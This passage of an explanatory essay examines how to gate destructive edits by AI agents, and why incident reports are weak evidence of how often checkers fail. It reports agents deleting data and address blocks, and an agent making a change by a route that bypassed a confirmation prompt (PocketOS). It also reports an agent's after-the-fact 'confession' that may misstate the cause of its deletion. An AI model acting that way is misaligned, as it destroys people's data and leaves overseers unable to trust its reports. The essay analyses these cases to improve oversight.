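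The list should show effects as well as code. Cloudflare's reviewers saw the program that would delete address blocks and found no problem with it. A 4,306-entry list of what it was about to delete would have been much harder to misunderstand. The plan should also name the target prominently, since neither of the gates that Kaya and colleagues tested could distinguish a clean-up of the test system from one of the live system.

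If an agent makes 200 edits a day and an engineer needs three minutes to review each one, approving them all takes ten hours a day. If only the 10 edits that delete or replace something need approval, it takes half an hour. The other 190 could still contain a wrong price or the wrong resistor, so the team accepts some risk in order to focus on the most destructive edits.

People also get used to clicking "yes". For years, Prisma's tool offered to reset the database when it found certain conflicts. It warned that all data would be lost, but one keystroke was enough to confirm. Asking the engineer to type the database's name would at least make them look at it. Confirmation prompts don't help if the agent can make the change another way, as it could at PocketOS.

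### What incident reports can't show

Companies rarely report a bad edit that a checker stopped. Suppose one company's checker stops 990 of 1,000 harmful edits, and another company has no checker but its agents make only 10 harmful edits. Both have 10 incidents to report. So the cases above can show how a checker fails, but not how often, and they can't be used to estimate *c*.

Collecting more cases doesn't show how often agents cause damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security products, lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate would also require the number of edits agents made in the same period. Collections can count one event twice if two accounts describe it differently, as may have happened with the two Prisma cases. They also mostly contain dramatic failures, because a deleted database is easier to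 notice than a slightly wrong number.

Incident reports change as investigations continue. Microsoft first said that a software defect had let the Front Door deployment of 29 October bypass its safety checks, according to The Stack. In the later account by Tiwari and colleagues, the configuration went through the checks and passed. The first account suggests fixing the defect that allowed the bypass, while the second suggests making the checks wait longer before approving a deployment. The preliminary review of the West US outage, which Petri quotes, attributes the outage to the program that expanded the list of devices, and only the later review explains why the safety check passed.

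Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks why someone made Google's policy change, whether a customer submitted it, and whether it was the first policy change since the new code arrived. The final report doesn't include the answers, so it's hard for outsiders to judge which check should have caught the blank fields.

An agent's explanation of its own mistake is even weaker evidence, and is less reliable than the log of its commands. Crane's account includes the agent's written "confession", but the language model wrote it after the deletion, in response to a question, and it may not describe what led to the deletion.

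Claims about what would have prevented an outage also benefit from hindsight. Cloudflare says that its new coding rules would have kept the code behind both of its 2025 outages from being released. One rule, written after the November crash, bans the instruction that caused it, `.unwrap()`, outside tests and build scripts. The ban doesn't cover the cause of the February 2026 outage, a parameter without a value.
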